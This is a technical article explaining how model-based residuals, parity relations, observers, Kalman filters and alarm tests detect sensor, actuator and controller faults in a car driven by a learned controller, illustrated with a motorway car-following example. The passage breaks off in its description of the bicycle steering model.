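# Detecting faults in learned driving controllers by comparing the vehicle with a model

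## What does a residual check compare, and what can go wrong in a learned driver?

Analytical redundancy is a technique from control engineering for finding faults in a machine while it runs. Engineers write a mathematical model of the machine, use it to compute what a sensor should read, and subtract that value from the actual reading to get the residual. The residual stays near zero while the machine and model agree, and a fault usually pushes it away from zero. Cars already carry a lot of fault-finding software, much of it required by emissions laws. In *Diagnosis in vehicles and other applications*, a set of lecture slides from Linköping University, Frisk estimates that diagnosis and supervision often take up more than half of the code in a car's control units. The newer problem is finding faults when a trained neural network sets how hard the car accelerates or brakes.

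A car follows another on a motorway, both at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The time gap, which is the distance between them divided by the follower's speed, is 1.5 s, so they are 37.5 m apart. A radar at the front of the follower measures the distance and the relative speed ten times a second, with random errors of about 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s. The relative speed is the leader's speed minus the follower's, so it equals the rate at which the distance grows and is negative when the cars are getting closer. Other sensors measure the follower's own speed and acceleration. A learned controller takes the distance, the relative speed and the follower's speed as inputs and outputs an acceleration command, which the engine and brakes must then deliver.

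### Checking without a second sensor

The obvious way to check a radar is to fit a second one and compare their readings. This is hardware redundancy, and its residual is the difference between two readings of the same quantity, y₁ − y₂. Analytical redundancy replaces the second reading with a calculation, so the residual becomes y₁ − f(y₃), where y₃ measures a different quantity and f is the model that connects the two. For the radar, f can be very simple. If the reported relative speed is −1 m/s for a whole second, the range should fall by 1 m. If the range stays at 37.5 m, the residual is 1 m, which is far larger than the noise, so one of the two signals must be wrong.

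In Frisk's view, even the crude checks in older cars, such as an alarm when a reading leaves its permitted range, rely on models, though very simple ones. A better model takes work to build, but it can reduce false alarms, distinguish between more faults and sometimes make a sensor unnecessary.

Detection means noticing that something is wrong, while isolation means working out which component is at fault. A single residual is rarely enough for isolation, but the pattern of changes across several residuals can identify the faulty component, as Frisk's engine example shows. A meter measures the air flowing into the engine. The flow past the throttle can also be calculated from the throttle angle and the pressures on either side, and the flow into the cylinders from the engine speed and the pressure in the intake manifold. In steady running all these flows are equal, so comparing any two gives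 a residual. A faulty air meter disturbs both residuals that use the meter but does not affect the one that compares the throttle and cylinder flows. With a faulty throttle-angle sensor, the unaffected residual is the one that compares the meter and cylinder flows.

Once a fault has been isolated, the vehicle has to respond. Collins, in *Vehicle Fault Detection and Isolation*, describes the response for an autonomous ground vehicle as a switch to a more suitable control system. On a motorway, the response needs care. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, want the vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition", such as by moving to the side of the road, and they warn that stopping can be dangerous in the left lane or in a tunnel. Isolation matters because the right manoeuvre depends on which part has failed. For example,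 a car with a faulty radar can still brake, but one with weak brakes needs more room than its controller is leaving.

Törngren and colleagues give several reasons why duplicating the main driving function, here the learned driver, does not establish that it is safe. Neither copy has been shown to be safe, a common cause can make both fail at once, and if the copies differ in design, someone has to decide which to trust when they disagree. Two identical neural networks given the same inputs, for example, make the same mistakes, so comparing their outputs would not reveal them. The paper instead proposes a simpler second channel, preferably built on explicit physical models, that takes over when the main one fails.

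Using several kinds of sensor does not remove the need for diagnosis either. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in cameras, radars and lidars (laser scanners that measure distance). It points out that software that merges data from these sensors may hide a degraded sensor without identifying it. Misalignment is particularly hard to detect, because each sensor can still appear healthy when their views of the road no longer line up.

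### What "learned" means here

A learned controller acquires its mapping from inputs to commands through training, either on data or by trial and error. In imitation learning, the data are recordings of human driving, and training adjusts the network until its output in each recorded situation is close to what the human did. In reinforcement learning, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward, perhaps positive for holding the gap and strongly negative for a collision. Training shifts the network towards commands that lead to higher reward. Either method can produce a camera-to-command network, which turns images directly into steering or acceleration commands. Such a network may not compute the gap as a separate number, which makes it harder to compare with a physical model.

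The controller in the motorway example is small for a learned controller. *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) simulates a very similar one, a four-layer network with ten units in each hidden layer. Its inputs are the gap, the relative speed, the car's own speed and two settings. Those layer sizes imply 291 adjustable numbers. Even in a network this small, no line of code specifies how hard to brake at a gap of 30 m, so an output can be wrong by two standards. It can differ from what the trained network should compute, or it can be computed correctly and still be bad driving.

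### Malfunction and inadequacy

Road-vehicle safety standards make much the same distinction. According to the scope text published by CSA Group, a Canadian standards body, the functional safety standard ISO 26262 addresses hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Possenti and colleagues explain that in the standard, a fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component fail, an error is a discrepancy between a value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended behaviour. In the motorway car, a damaged radar circuit would be the fault, a range reading 5 m too long would be the error, and losing the intended 1.5 s gap would be the failure. Fault-diagnosis specialists use "fault" in nearly the same way, to mean an unpermitted deviation of a sensor, actuator, computer or program from its intended condition.

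The first edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011), since withdrawn, expressly excluded nominal performance, meaning how well an intact system performs. The systems it listed there included adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or time gap. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", where the specification is inadequate or the parts work as built but not well enough for the situation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a sensor that cannot detect an obstacle in certain lighting. Poor decisions also count, since ISO 21448 has a subclause on the insufficiencies of planning algorithms. ISO 21448 excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

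Some problems are hard to assign to one standard. Possenti and colleagues acknowledge that a sensor whose calibration drifts with age may fall under either, depending on the safety analysis, and a cracked lens that lets in moisture combines a hardware fault with a weather problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the extra effort needed to keep two frameworks consistent. A network trained on wrongly labelled recordings would also be hard to classify, because "design fault" and "insufficiency" describe it about equally well.

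The distinction between a malfunction and an inadequate controller matters for residuals, though, because a residual measures departure from a nominal model, which describes the system when it is working properly. A malfunction is almost by definition such a departure, but a controller that is intact and inadequate doesn't depart from the model unless the model describes good driving as well as a working car.

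### Three residuals and four cases

There are at least three things one could compare in the motorway car, and it helps to keep their names apart.

The vehicle-response residual compares the measured motion with the motion physics predicts from the commands and the other sensors. If the commanded acceleration is −2 m/s², the car should slow by 2 m/s in one second. The radar check above, which compares range with relative speed, is also of this type.

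The driving-behaviour residual compares what the car does, or what its controller commands, with what a reference driver would do in the same situation. The reference is usually a car-following model, a formula that calculates acceleration from the car's speed, its gap to the car ahead and the relative speed of the two cars.

The controller-output residual compares the command that reaches the vehicle with the range of commands the known network can produce from its measured inputs. The comparison needs a range because the inputs are noisy. A reading of 37.5 m may mean a true value of 37.4 or 37.6 m, and the network's output differs slightly between the two. The residual is zero when the command is within the range.

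| What has gone wrong | Vehicle-response residual | Driving-behaviour residual | Controller-output residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased radar: range reads 5 m too long | Jumps if the bias starts suddenly; a constant bias then leaves no trace unless another sensor also measures the gap | Small if the reference model reads the same radar | Zero: the command is correct for the input |
| Weak brake: 60% of the commanded deceleration | Clear whenever the car brakes | May grow if it uses the car's motion; little if it uses the command | Zero, unless the check reads what the brake applies |
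| Corrupted network computation | Near zero: the car obeys the wrong command | Clear if the command is far from the reference | Clear once the command leaves the range |
| Intact network, bad decision | Near zero | Clear, if the reference is right for the situation | Zero |

The result in the radar row depends on which signal is biased. If the range reads 5 m too long, the controller closes the gap until the reported range is 37.5 m and the true gap is 32.5 m, a time gap of 1.3 s. From then on, the reported range is steady and the relative speed is zero, so the two signals agree. A bias in the relative speed is easier to detect. If the radar reports +0.5 m/s while the range stays constant, the disagreement reaches 1 m after two seconds.

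Lan and colleagues offer some evidence for this row and for the controller-output column. In their simulation the leader sent its position and speed by radio, and they added an oscillating error of up to 5 m to the position or up to 1 m/s to the speed. Both times the command stayed inside the network's computed range, so the controller-output check missed the fault. A prediction of the gap, in effect a vehicle-response check, caught it. The test was favourable because the errors kept changing, unlike a constant bias, and the simulated measurement noise never exceeded 0.001, a hundredth of the typical radar error in the motorway car. Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti (2024), in *Systematic Review*, reviewed 203 studies of anomaly detection in connected and autonomous vehicles and found that researchers often injected artificial attacks and faults into the data themselves.

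With the weak brake, a command of −2 m/s² produces only −1.2 m/s², so after one second the car is 0.8 m/s faster than the model predicts. The fault doesn't show while the car cruises. The controller can also partly hide it, because it receives the shrinking gap as input and may respond with a stronger command. The car then drives almost normally, and a comparison with a reference driver may show little, even though the vehicle-response residual is clear.

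A flipped bit in one of the network's stored numbers could corrupt its computation, so that it outputs +0.5 m/s² instead of −1 m/s². Possenti and colleagues mention AVFI, a tool that injects faults into a simulated car's neural networks and sensors. Lan and colleagues added an error of up to 0.3 m/s² directly to the command. Their controller-output check caught the error when they computed the network's output range exactly, but missed it when they used a looser approximation. Any such check needs an uncorrupted copy of the network to compute the range from.

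An intact network can also give a wrong command. Suppose the leader starts to brake at 3 m/s², and the network, which met few such situations in training, outputs a command of zero. The car stays at 25 m/s. The gap is 36 m after one second and 24 m after three seconds, and after five seconds the cars collide at a closing speed of 15 m/s.

Apart from noise, every vehicle-response residual is zero during those five seconds, up to the moment of impact. The command is zero, so the model predicts a constant 25 m/s, and the speed sensor reads 25 m/s. The relative speed falls by 3 m/s every second, and the range shrinks exactly as that relative speed implies. In symbols, the acceleration check is r = a − G(u), where u is the command, a is the measured acceleration and G(u) is the acceleration that a healthy car produces in response to u. If the car is healthy, a equals G(u), so r is zero for any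 u. A more precise model of the tyres or brakes would not help, because the model takes the command as given and contains nothing about which command would have been sensible.

The controller-output residual is zero too, since the network does produce zero from those inputs. Only the comparison with a reference driver reveals the mistake: a reference that brakes as hard as the leader would differ from the network's command by 3 m/s². But the result depends heavily on the reference. Suppose the leader is slowing down in an exit lane, and a camera-based controller holds its speed because its own lane is clear. A car-following formula that still treats the exiting car as the leader, and uses only its speed and distance, would call for braking and give the same 3 m/s² residual, although the controller has done nothing wrong.

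## How is a residual computed, and when does it raise an alarm?

*Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (Chow and Willsky, 1984) divides fault detection into generating residuals and deciding from them whether something has failed. In the motorway car, the radar reports the gap and relative speed every 0.1 s, both with small errors, and the detector uses these reports to decide whether to raise an alarm.

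### Checking the radar against itself

The comparison of range with relative speed works over a window of any length W. With d for the gap and vᵣ for the relative speed,

d(t) − d(t − W) = ∫ vᵣ dt, integrated from t − W to t.

The radar measures everything in this equation, so subtracting the right side from the left gives a residual. Engineers call such an equation a parity relation, meaning that it links measured signals and holds as long as none of them is faulty. Massoumnia, Verghese and Willsky (1986), in *Failure Detection and Identification in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, call the principle temporal redundancy because it uses the signals' history, whereas comparing two identical sensors requires only their readings at a single instant.

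A relative-speed bias of 0.5 m/s is much easier to detect over a longer window. Each range reading has an error of about 0.1 m, so the difference between two of them has an error of about 0.14 m (√2 × 0.1). Over one step of 0.1 s, that corresponds to a speed error of 1.4 m/s, which would hide the bias. Over 2 s, it corresponds to only 0.07 m/s. Noise in the relative-speed readings raises the total error over 2 s to only about 0.15 m, while the bias accumulates to 1 m.

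A longer window would make the bias stand out even more, but the alarm would come later and harmless errors would add up for longer. A calibration offset of 0.05 m/s, for instance, contributes 0.1 m over 2 s and 0.5 m over 10 s. The window also determines how long a fault stays visible. If the range suddenly reads 5 m too long, the residual jumps to 5 m and returns to zero 2 s later, when the readings at both ends of the window contain the same bias.

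The relation holds only if the radar follows the same car throughout the window. When another driver cuts in 20 m ahead, the gap drops from 37.5 m to 20 m between two readings, and the residual is −17.5 m even though nothing is broken. The program therefore has to restart the window whenever the radar switches to a different car.

*Fault Detection And Identification With Application To Advanced Vehicle Control Systems* (Douglas, Chung and colleagues, 1997) describes a monitoring system for a car that also travels at 25 m/s. The system does not monitor range sensors, because no other instrument on the vehicle provides the same information. That is right for a sensor that reports only range. A radar that measures relative speed separately, from the frequency shift of the echo, allows a check on changes in the range, though not on the range itself. A fault that corrupts both signals consistently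 would still go undetected.

### Finding parity relations systematically

Finding a relation by inspection is easy for a radar and much harder for a system with dozens of signals. The general method goes back to Chow's MIT thesis, *Failure Detection System Design Methodology* (1980). Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, set it out for a linear model that advances in steps:

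x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

Here x is the state, meaning the quantities that determine how the system moves next, u is the known input, y is the set of measurements, and k counts the steps. If the input is zero, successive measurements equal Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on, where x is the state at the start of the window. A parity relation of order n is a row of weights w for which

w [C; CA; …; CAⁿ] = 0, with the matrices stacked on top of one another.

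The unknown state then cancels, so the weighted sum of the measurements is zero for every possible motion. If the input isn't zero, the program uses the model to compute the input's contribution and subtracts it from the sum.

For the radar, the state is the gap and the relative speed. If neither car accelerates, A adds 0.1 × vᵣ to the gap at each step and leaves vᵣ alone. Suitable weights are +1 on the new gap, −1 on the old gap and −0.1 on the old relative speed, so that

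new gap − old gap − 0.1 × old vᵣ = 0.

Adding twenty of these one-step relations gives a 2 s check. Chow and colleagues note that one can also solve a parity relation for a single measurement. The other terms then form a "synthetic measurement" to compare with the real one.

The assumption that neither car accelerates is a weak point. If the leader brakes at 3 m/s², each relative-speed reading is out of date by the end of its step, and over 2 s the errors add up to 0.3 m, twice the noise. The follower has no sensor for the leader's braking, but averaging the old and new relative speeds makes it cancel:

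new gap − old gap − 0.1 × (old vᵣ + new vᵣ)/2 = 0.

This holds for any acceleration that stays constant during the step. Designing a residual so that an unknown input cancels is called disturbance decoupling. *Multiple Faults Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (Van der Ploeg, Alirezaei and colleagues, 2020) expresses it as two conditions on the filter that produces the residual: the unknown states and disturbances must cancel, and the fault must not. Both conditions can hold only if the fault affects the measurements in a way that the disturbances could not.

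Exact cancellation also requires an exact model. A loaded car responds differently to the same brake pressure than an empty one, so weights that cancel the state for one leave a remainder for the other. Chow and Willsky looked for the weights that minimize the worst-case remainder. Chow and colleagues later called that optimization complex, said its answer depends on the operating point, and proposed a simpler method. The engineer picks a set of representative models, perhaps an empty car and a loaded one, puts their stacked matrices side by side and applies a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization. This produces a list of candidate relations, ordered by how nearly each one cancels across all the models. The radar relation would rank high because the load doesn't affect how gap and relative speed are connected. A relation between brake pressure and speed would rank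 lower.

The idea of ranking relations came from flight tests on the F-8, a research aircraft with digital flight controls. Engineers in those tests assessed the reliability of each source of information separately. Chow and colleagues note that a less robust relation, though ranked lower, can still be valuable if it reacts very strongly to one particular failure.

### Running a model alongside the car

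A parity relation discards everything older than its window, whereas an observer keeps a running estimate x̂ of the state. In continuous time, with A and B now describing rates of change, the observer is

dx̂/dt = A x̂ + B u + L (y − C x̂).

The term in brackets is the residual, r = y − C x̂. The gain L determines how far the residual moves the estimate towards the measurement. Interval observers compute guaranteed bounds on the state instead of a single estimate. Other designs take the prediction from a trained network.

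To see what a fault does, suppose the actuators deliver u + fₐ instead of u, and the sensors report C x + fₛ + η, where η is noise. Subtracting the observer's equation from the car's gives the behaviour of the estimation error e = x − x̂:

de/dt = (A − LC) e + B fₐ − L fₛ − L η

r = C e + fₛ + η

*Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues, 2019) derives the same equations for a corrupted sensor. The equations no longer contain the command u, so this residual, like the simpler acceleration check, cannot detect a bad command that the car obeys.

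The equations also don't assume a particular form for the fault. Massoumnia and colleagues list some forms an actuator fault can take: a constant b for a bias, −u for an actuator that does not respond, and h − u for one stuck at the value h. The weak brake in the motorway car delivers 60% of the commanded deceleration, so fₐ = −0.4u.

The car's own speed is a convenient example because the gain is a single number, ℓ. When the controller commands −2 m/s², the weak brake contributes fₐ = 0.8 m/s², and the residual rises towards 0.8/ℓ with a time constant of 1/ℓ. With ℓ = 0.5 per second, the residual approaches 1.6 m/s over several seconds, while with ℓ = 2 per second it gets most of the way to 0.4 m/s within one second.

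A low gain makes the fault look bigger, but it also magnifies the effect of everything the model omits. A 1% uphill slope slows the car by about 0.1 m/s², which leaves a residual of −0.2 m/s when ℓ = 0.5. Without any correction, the slope would produce an error of 1 m/s in ten seconds. A high gain shrinks the effects of both the brake and the slope until sensor noise hides them. The ratio between the two effects is eight to one at any gain, so tuning the gain can't distinguish a fault from a slope.

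A constant bias in the speed sensor is harder to detect. The estimate moves towards the biased reading, and the residual fades with the same time constant, 1/ℓ. A high gain therefore leaves very little time to detect the bias.

### Giving each fault its own direction

With several measurements, the residual is a list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, proposed choosing L so that the direction identifies the fault. The thesis was about systems that restructure themselves after a failure, and such a system has to identify what has failed before it can compensate.

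In Beard's simplest case, the sensors determine the whole state. One can then choose L so that A − LC equals −λ times the identity matrix, where λ is a positive number. Every component of the error then decays at the same rate without affecting the others, so an actuator fault produces an error that always points in the direction in which the actuator acts. A sensor fault constrains the residual less precisely, generally to a plane rather than a single direction.

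For the motorway car, the state consists of the gap, the relative speed and the follower's own speed. A weak brake makes the follower's speed higher than predicted and the relative speed lower than predicted by the same amount. The gap residual stays at zero because the observer predicts the gap from the measured relative speed, which is correct. If the leader brakes, only the relative-speed residual changes. A biased relative-speed signal affects the relative-speed residual briefly and the gap residual for as long as the bias lasts. A biased range signal affects only the gap residual, and the effect fades.

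According to Beard, a filter designed to estimate the state will detect faults well only by coincidence, because an estimator suppresses all errors, while a detection filter has to make some of them stand out. Jones (1973) developed the method further in another MIT thesis, *Failure detection in linear systems*, and engineers now call these detection filters Beard-Jones filters.

When the sensors do not determine the whole state, a single filter may not be enough. Douglas and colleagues needed three filters to cover eight sensors and two actuators. Grouping the faults was also difficult. Six of the sensors could be divided between two filters in ten ways, but six of those ways produced an unstable filter.

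### Letting the noise set the gain

A Kalman filter is an observer whose gain follows from the expected size of the errors. At each step it predicts the state and the variance of the prediction error, compares the predicted measurement with the real one, and corrects the estimate. The difference between the two measurements is called the innovation, and it serves as the residual. Its covariance is

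S = C P Cᵀ + R,

where P is the covariance of the prediction error and R that of the sensor noise. The gain is K = P Cᵀ S⁻¹. An uncertain prediction raises the gain, and a noisy sensor lowers it.

Suppose the follower's speed sensor has a random error of 0.1 m/s, and the model's speed prediction gains a further random error of 0.01 m/s in each 0.1 s step. The gain then settles at about 0.095, and the innovation has a standard deviation of 0.105 m/s. When the controller commands −2 m/s², the weak brake adds 0.08 m/s to the prediction error at every step, and the innovation rises towards 0.84 m/s, or eight standard deviations. On average it passes three standard deviations after half a second and five after one second.

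Hashemi and colleagues call the Kalman filter the standard choice for this kind of detection, which is somewhat at odds with Beard's warning. The filter is attractive because, if the model and the noise figures are right, its innovations in normal operation are Gaussian with zero mean and known covariance, and are independent from one step to the next. Designers can therefore calculate how often a given limit will cause false alarms. However, a Kalman filter does not give each fault its own direction.

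Real vehicles are nonlinear, so the extended Kalman filter replaces the equations with a linear approximation around the current estimate at every step. Shui, Duan and colleagues (2018) warn in *A Nonlinear Analytical Redundancy Method for Sensor Fault Diagnosis* that linearizing a model adds errors, and they derive parity relations from the nonlinear equations instead. These relations are valid only near a particular operating point, so an engineer still has to divide the operating conditions into regions beforehand.

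### Working out which part has failed

Massoumnia and colleagues treat isolating one of two faults as the fundamental problem, which requires finding a residual that responds to one fault but not the other. For larger systems, they specify in advance which residuals each fault should affect.

The motorway car can compare its acceleration command, speed sensor and accelerometer in pairs. The logic is the same as in Frisk's engine example, with one extra row for a car with no fault.

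| Cause | Command and speed | Command and accelerometer | Speed and accelerometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak brake | Disturbed | Disturbed | Unaffected |
| Faulty speed sensor | Disturbed | Unaffected | Disturbed |
| Faulty accelerometer | Unaffected | Disturbed | Disturbed |
| Healthy car on a hill missing from the model | Disturbed | Unaffected | Disturbed |

The last row arises because an accelerometer registers the forces from the tyres and the air but not gravity. On a slope, its reading therefore still agrees with a command that sets the braking force, but the speed changes by more or less than either implies. A program that checks only for the three fault patterns would wrongly report a faulty speed sensor.

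A designer could treat the slope as an unknown disturbance and use only the residual that the slope doesn't affect, which compares the command with the accelerometer reading. But that residual alone cannot distinguish a weak brake from a faulty accelerometer. To tell these faults apart without hills affecting the check, the car needs the slope from another source, such as a map with gradients.

The program also can't tell which components have failed when two fail at once. If the brake and the speed sensor fail together, they disturb all three residuals, but so does any other pair of faults. Massoumnia and colleagues show that some choices of pattern can even lead the program to name a component that is working. Assigning one residual to each fault avoids these problems, though not every system allows it.

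Adding a simple equation can sometimes separate two faults that a filter confuses. The main filter in Douglas and colleagues' design could not distinguish a faulty sensor for the mass of air in the intake manifold from a faulty temperature sensor. Leaving the air-mass reading out of a second filter did not help, because a temperature bias then produced only a brief response. Adding the gas law, which makes manifold pressure proportional to air mass at a given temperature, solved the problem. The readings violate this relation when the air-mass sensor is faulty but not when the temperature sensor is.

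Sometimes no linear filter can separate two faults in the same component. A brake that delivers 60% of the command and a brake with a constant error of +0.8 m/s² produce identical residuals at a command of −2 m/s². Van der Ploeg and colleagues separate such faults by regression, fitting both explanations to the residual as conditions change. At −1 m/s², for example, the missing 40% is 0.4 m/s², while the constant error is still 0.8 m/s². They tested the method in simulation on the steering of an automated vehicle and proved that, for constant faults, the estimation error shrinks to zero exponentially. The method needs the command to vary, because both explanations would fit equally well if the car always braked equally hard.

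### Choosing an alarm limit

The simplest decision rule raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a fixed limit. At ten readings a second, a car checks each residual 36,000 times an hour. If the residuals are independent and Gaussian, the probability that one falls more than three standard deviations from zero is 0.0027, so a limit at that distance gives about 97 false alarms an hour. At five standard deviations the probability is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, or one false alarm in about 48 hours of driving.

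Even at that rate, a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would produce about 20,000 false alarms daily from this one residual. A false alarm may itself have consequences if the vehicle responds by switching to another controller or leaving its lane. Hu and Seiler analyse a system in which a detection algorithm switches between two actuators, and they calculate the hourly failure rate of the whole system, including the algorithm. They believe aerospace applications will need rigorous methods of this kind before analytical redundancy is acceptable.

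Raising the limit delays the alarm. For the weak brake under a command of −2 m/s², going from three standard deviations to five adds about half a second, during which a car at 25 m/s travels about 12 m.

When there are several residuals, the chi-squared test combines them into one number,

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where Σ is their covariance in normal operation. For independent residuals, z is the sum of the squares of each residual divided by its standard deviation. Hashemi and colleagues give the formula that turns a desired false-alarm rate into a limit on z. With two residuals, a limit of 11.8 gives the same rate as three standard deviations on a single one. If both residuals are 2.5 standard deviations from zero, z is 12.5 and the alarm sounds, although neither would have triggered it alone. The test is less sensitive to a fault that affects only one residual: a deviation of 3.2 standard deviations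 gives a z of just 10.2 if the other residual is zero.

Hashemi and colleagues also propose smoothing the residual with a low-pass filter before the test, because noise usually varies faster than faults do. According to their formula, a filter with a cut-off of 1 radian per second would reduce the standard deviation of the motorway car's residuals to about a fifth of its unfiltered value. It would also delay a slow change by about 1.4 s. They are mainly concerned with deliberate attacks, and they note that an attacker who knows the cut-off can hide changes at frequencies above it.

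### Adding up small deviations

A fixed limit judges each reading alone. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which comes from industrial quality control, accumulates evidence over time. It divides each residual by its standard deviation to get s(k) and computes

G(k) = max(0, G(k−1) + s(k) − ν),

with an alarm when G exceeds a limit h. The allowance ν, often about 0.5, makes the sum fall back towards zero in normal operation. A parallel sum with −s(k) covers deviations in the negative direction.

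During gentle braking, the CUSUM detects the weak brake much sooner than the fixed limit does. At a command of −0.5 m/s², the weak brake leaves a residual of only two standard deviations. A fixed limit of five standard deviations would take more than a minute on average to raise an alarm, and few drivers brake gently for that long. For the CUSUM with ν = 0.5, a limit of h = 13.2 gives roughly the same false-alarm rate, by a standard approximation for independent Gaussian residuals. The sum reaches that limit in about 2 s. The fixed limit is faster only when a residual jumps, and then by no more than one or two readings.

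The same aerospace research that produced parity relations also tried a more elaborate test, described in *A dual-mode generalized likelihood ratio approach to self-reorganizing digital flight control system*. The test monitors the output of a Kalman filter and searches for the time the failure occurred, so that older, fault-free data don't dilute the evidence.

### Why real residuals do worse

All these false-alarm rates assume independent Gaussian residuals with zero mean and a known standard deviation. None of these assumptions holds for a real car on the road. Even the 1% slope shifts the innovation in the Kalman filter described above by about 0.1 m/s, or one standard deviation. The table compares the ideal rates with the rates on that slope and the rates when the residual's standard deviation is 25% larger than the designer assumed.

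| Limit, in assumed standard deviations | False alarms if the model is right | On a 1% slope | With 25% more spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 an hour | 820 an hour | 590 an hour |
| 4 | 2.3 an hour | 49 an hour | 49 an hour |
| 5 | One in 48 hours | 1.1 an hour | 2.3 an hour |
| 6 | One in 14,000 hours | One in 97 hours | One in 18 hours |

The higher the limit, the more the false-alarm rate depends on the model being right. With a limit of six standard deviations, a spread 25% larger than assumed multiplies the rate by about 800. The lowest calculated false-alarm rates are therefore the least trustworthy, because they depend on the far tails of the distribution, which nobody has measured.

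A model error is more likely to cause a false alarm with the CUSUM than with a fixed limit, because the CUSUM is as sensitive to a slight error in the model as it is to a slightly weak brake. On the 1% slope, the sum grows by about 0.5 per reading once the residual has settled, and the program reports the hill as a fault after roughly four seconds.

Correlation makes another common remedy, waiting for several readings in a row to exceed the threshold, much less effective. With independent residuals, three consecutive readings beyond three standard deviations on the same side would occur about once in 5,600 hours. But slopes, headwinds and warm brakes last for many readings, so one reading over the threshold makes the next more likely. On a 2% slope, which shifts the innovation by two standard deviations, three in a row would occur about every 30 seconds.

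Better statistics can't fix this, because the residual alone doesn't show whether a lasting shift comes from the car or from the model. Chow and Willsky argued that robustness should come from how the residuals are generated, and Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985), in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems*, likewise treated robustness as depending largely on how reliable the underlying relations are. For the motorway car, measuring the slope would help more than any refinement of the test.

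### Limits that change with the driving

If the model error is predictable, the alarm limit can vary with it. Suppose a healthy car's deceleration may differ from the command by up to 10%. This can shift the residual by two standard deviations at −2 m/s² and by six at −6 m/s², so a fixed limit of five standard deviations would raise false alarms in many emergency stops. An adaptive limit adds an allowance proportional to the command. At −2 m/s² the limit would be about 0.74 m/s, still below the 0.84 m/s residual that the weak brake produces. At −1 m/s² the limit is 0.63 m/s but the weak brake's residual reaches only 0.42 m/s, so the fault would probably go unnoticed until the car brakes harder.

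A detector can also compute its limits from recent data. *Concurrent Error Detection in Embedded Digital Control of Nonlinear Autonomous Systems* (Momtaz, Amarnath and Chatterjee, 2020) uses an extended Kalman filter and compares a weighted sum of the estimated states before and after each measurement. The limits are the mean of this difference over a moving window, plus or minus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation. In a quadcopter test, the limits narrowed while the vehicle hovered and widened when it began a sharp turn. The paper also applies the method to a steer-by-wire system, in which a motor turns the front wheels without a mechanical link to the steering wheel.

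This approach needs no explicit estimate of the model error, but it can miss a fault that develops slowly, because the limits shift as the fault becomes part of the recent past. Momtaz and colleagues suggest an additional check for slowly changing failures. A brake that loses strength over several months would need this check, because its residuals on any given day look much like those of the day before.

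## How well do vehicle-dynamics models find sensor and actuator faults?

Most tests on automated vehicles use one of two models, one for speeding up and slowing down and the other for steering. In the published tests, both models usually revealed the faults researchers introduced. The tests provide much less evidence about false alarms, because some runs lasted only seconds, while a usable detector should go many hours between false alarms.

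### The longitudinal model and the lag of real cars

The calculations so far have assumed that a healthy car delivers the commanded acceleration at once. Kontar and Ahn (2022), in *Bayesian Methods in Automated Vehicle's Car-following Uncertainties*, use a more realistic model with two parameters:

da/dt = (K u − a) / T

Here u is the commanded acceleration and a is the actual acceleration. T is the actuation lag, and K is the share of the commanded acceleration that the car eventually delivers. A perfect car would have K = 1 and T = 0, while the weak brake in the motorway car has K = 0.6. Because acceleration is the rate of change of speed, the model links the command, the accelerometer and the speed sensor. It can reveal a weak or sluggish brake, an unresponsive throttle, or a bias in either sensor. The model doesn't include the gap, so radar faults need the separate range check.

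In *Experimental study and modeling of the lower-level controller of automated vehicle*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) measured the lag on two automated cars over 21 runs in which one car tracked a preset speed profile and the other followed it. With the gain K fixed at 1, a lag of 1.08 s fit the acceleration data best. A more detailed model gave a pure delay of 0.78 s and a gain of 0.73.

A lag of this size can make a healthy car look faulty if the model omits it. One second after a command of −2 m/s², a healthy car with a 1.08 s lag has slowed by 0.7 m/s, but a model without the lag predicts 2 m/s. The residual is therefore 1.3 m/s, more than the 0.8 m/s that the weak brake would cause in a car that responded instantly. Adding the lag to the model removes this error but delays detection of the real fault. With the Kalman filter from the previous section, the weak brake's average residual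 would pass five standard deviations after about 2.2 s instead of one second. At 25 m/s, the car would travel about 30 m in the extra time.

The gain is harder to estimate. Liu and colleagues also fitted an improved model, whose parameters imply a gain of about 0.36 for a steady command but about 0.8 for one that oscillates with a period of roughly twelve seconds. The data came from oscillating traffic, so they probably provide little information about steady braking. On runs that the researchers had not used for fitting, the improved model had a typical error of 0.3 m/s², against 0.5 m/s² for the simple lag. At a command of −0.5 m/s², the weak brake changes the acceleration by only 0.2 m/s², which is less than either model's typical error.

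Kontar and Ahn propose estimating K and T continuously while the car drives, to retune the controller when a change in either parameter threatens stability. A fall in K from 1 to 0.6 would also be a sign of a weak brake, although a heavy load or a hill would shift the estimate too.

### The bicycle model

The usual steering model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, which is why engineers call it the single-track or bicycle model. It has one equation for sideways motion and one for rotation:

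m (dv/dt + V r) = F₁ + F₂

I dr/dt = l₁ F₁ − l₂ F₂

V is the forward speed, v the sideways speed and r the yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. The car has mass m and rotational inertia I, and its axles lie at distances l₁ and l₂ from its centre of gravity. Each sideways tyre force F is proportional to the slip angle, the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels, with the cornering stiffness as the constant of proportionality.

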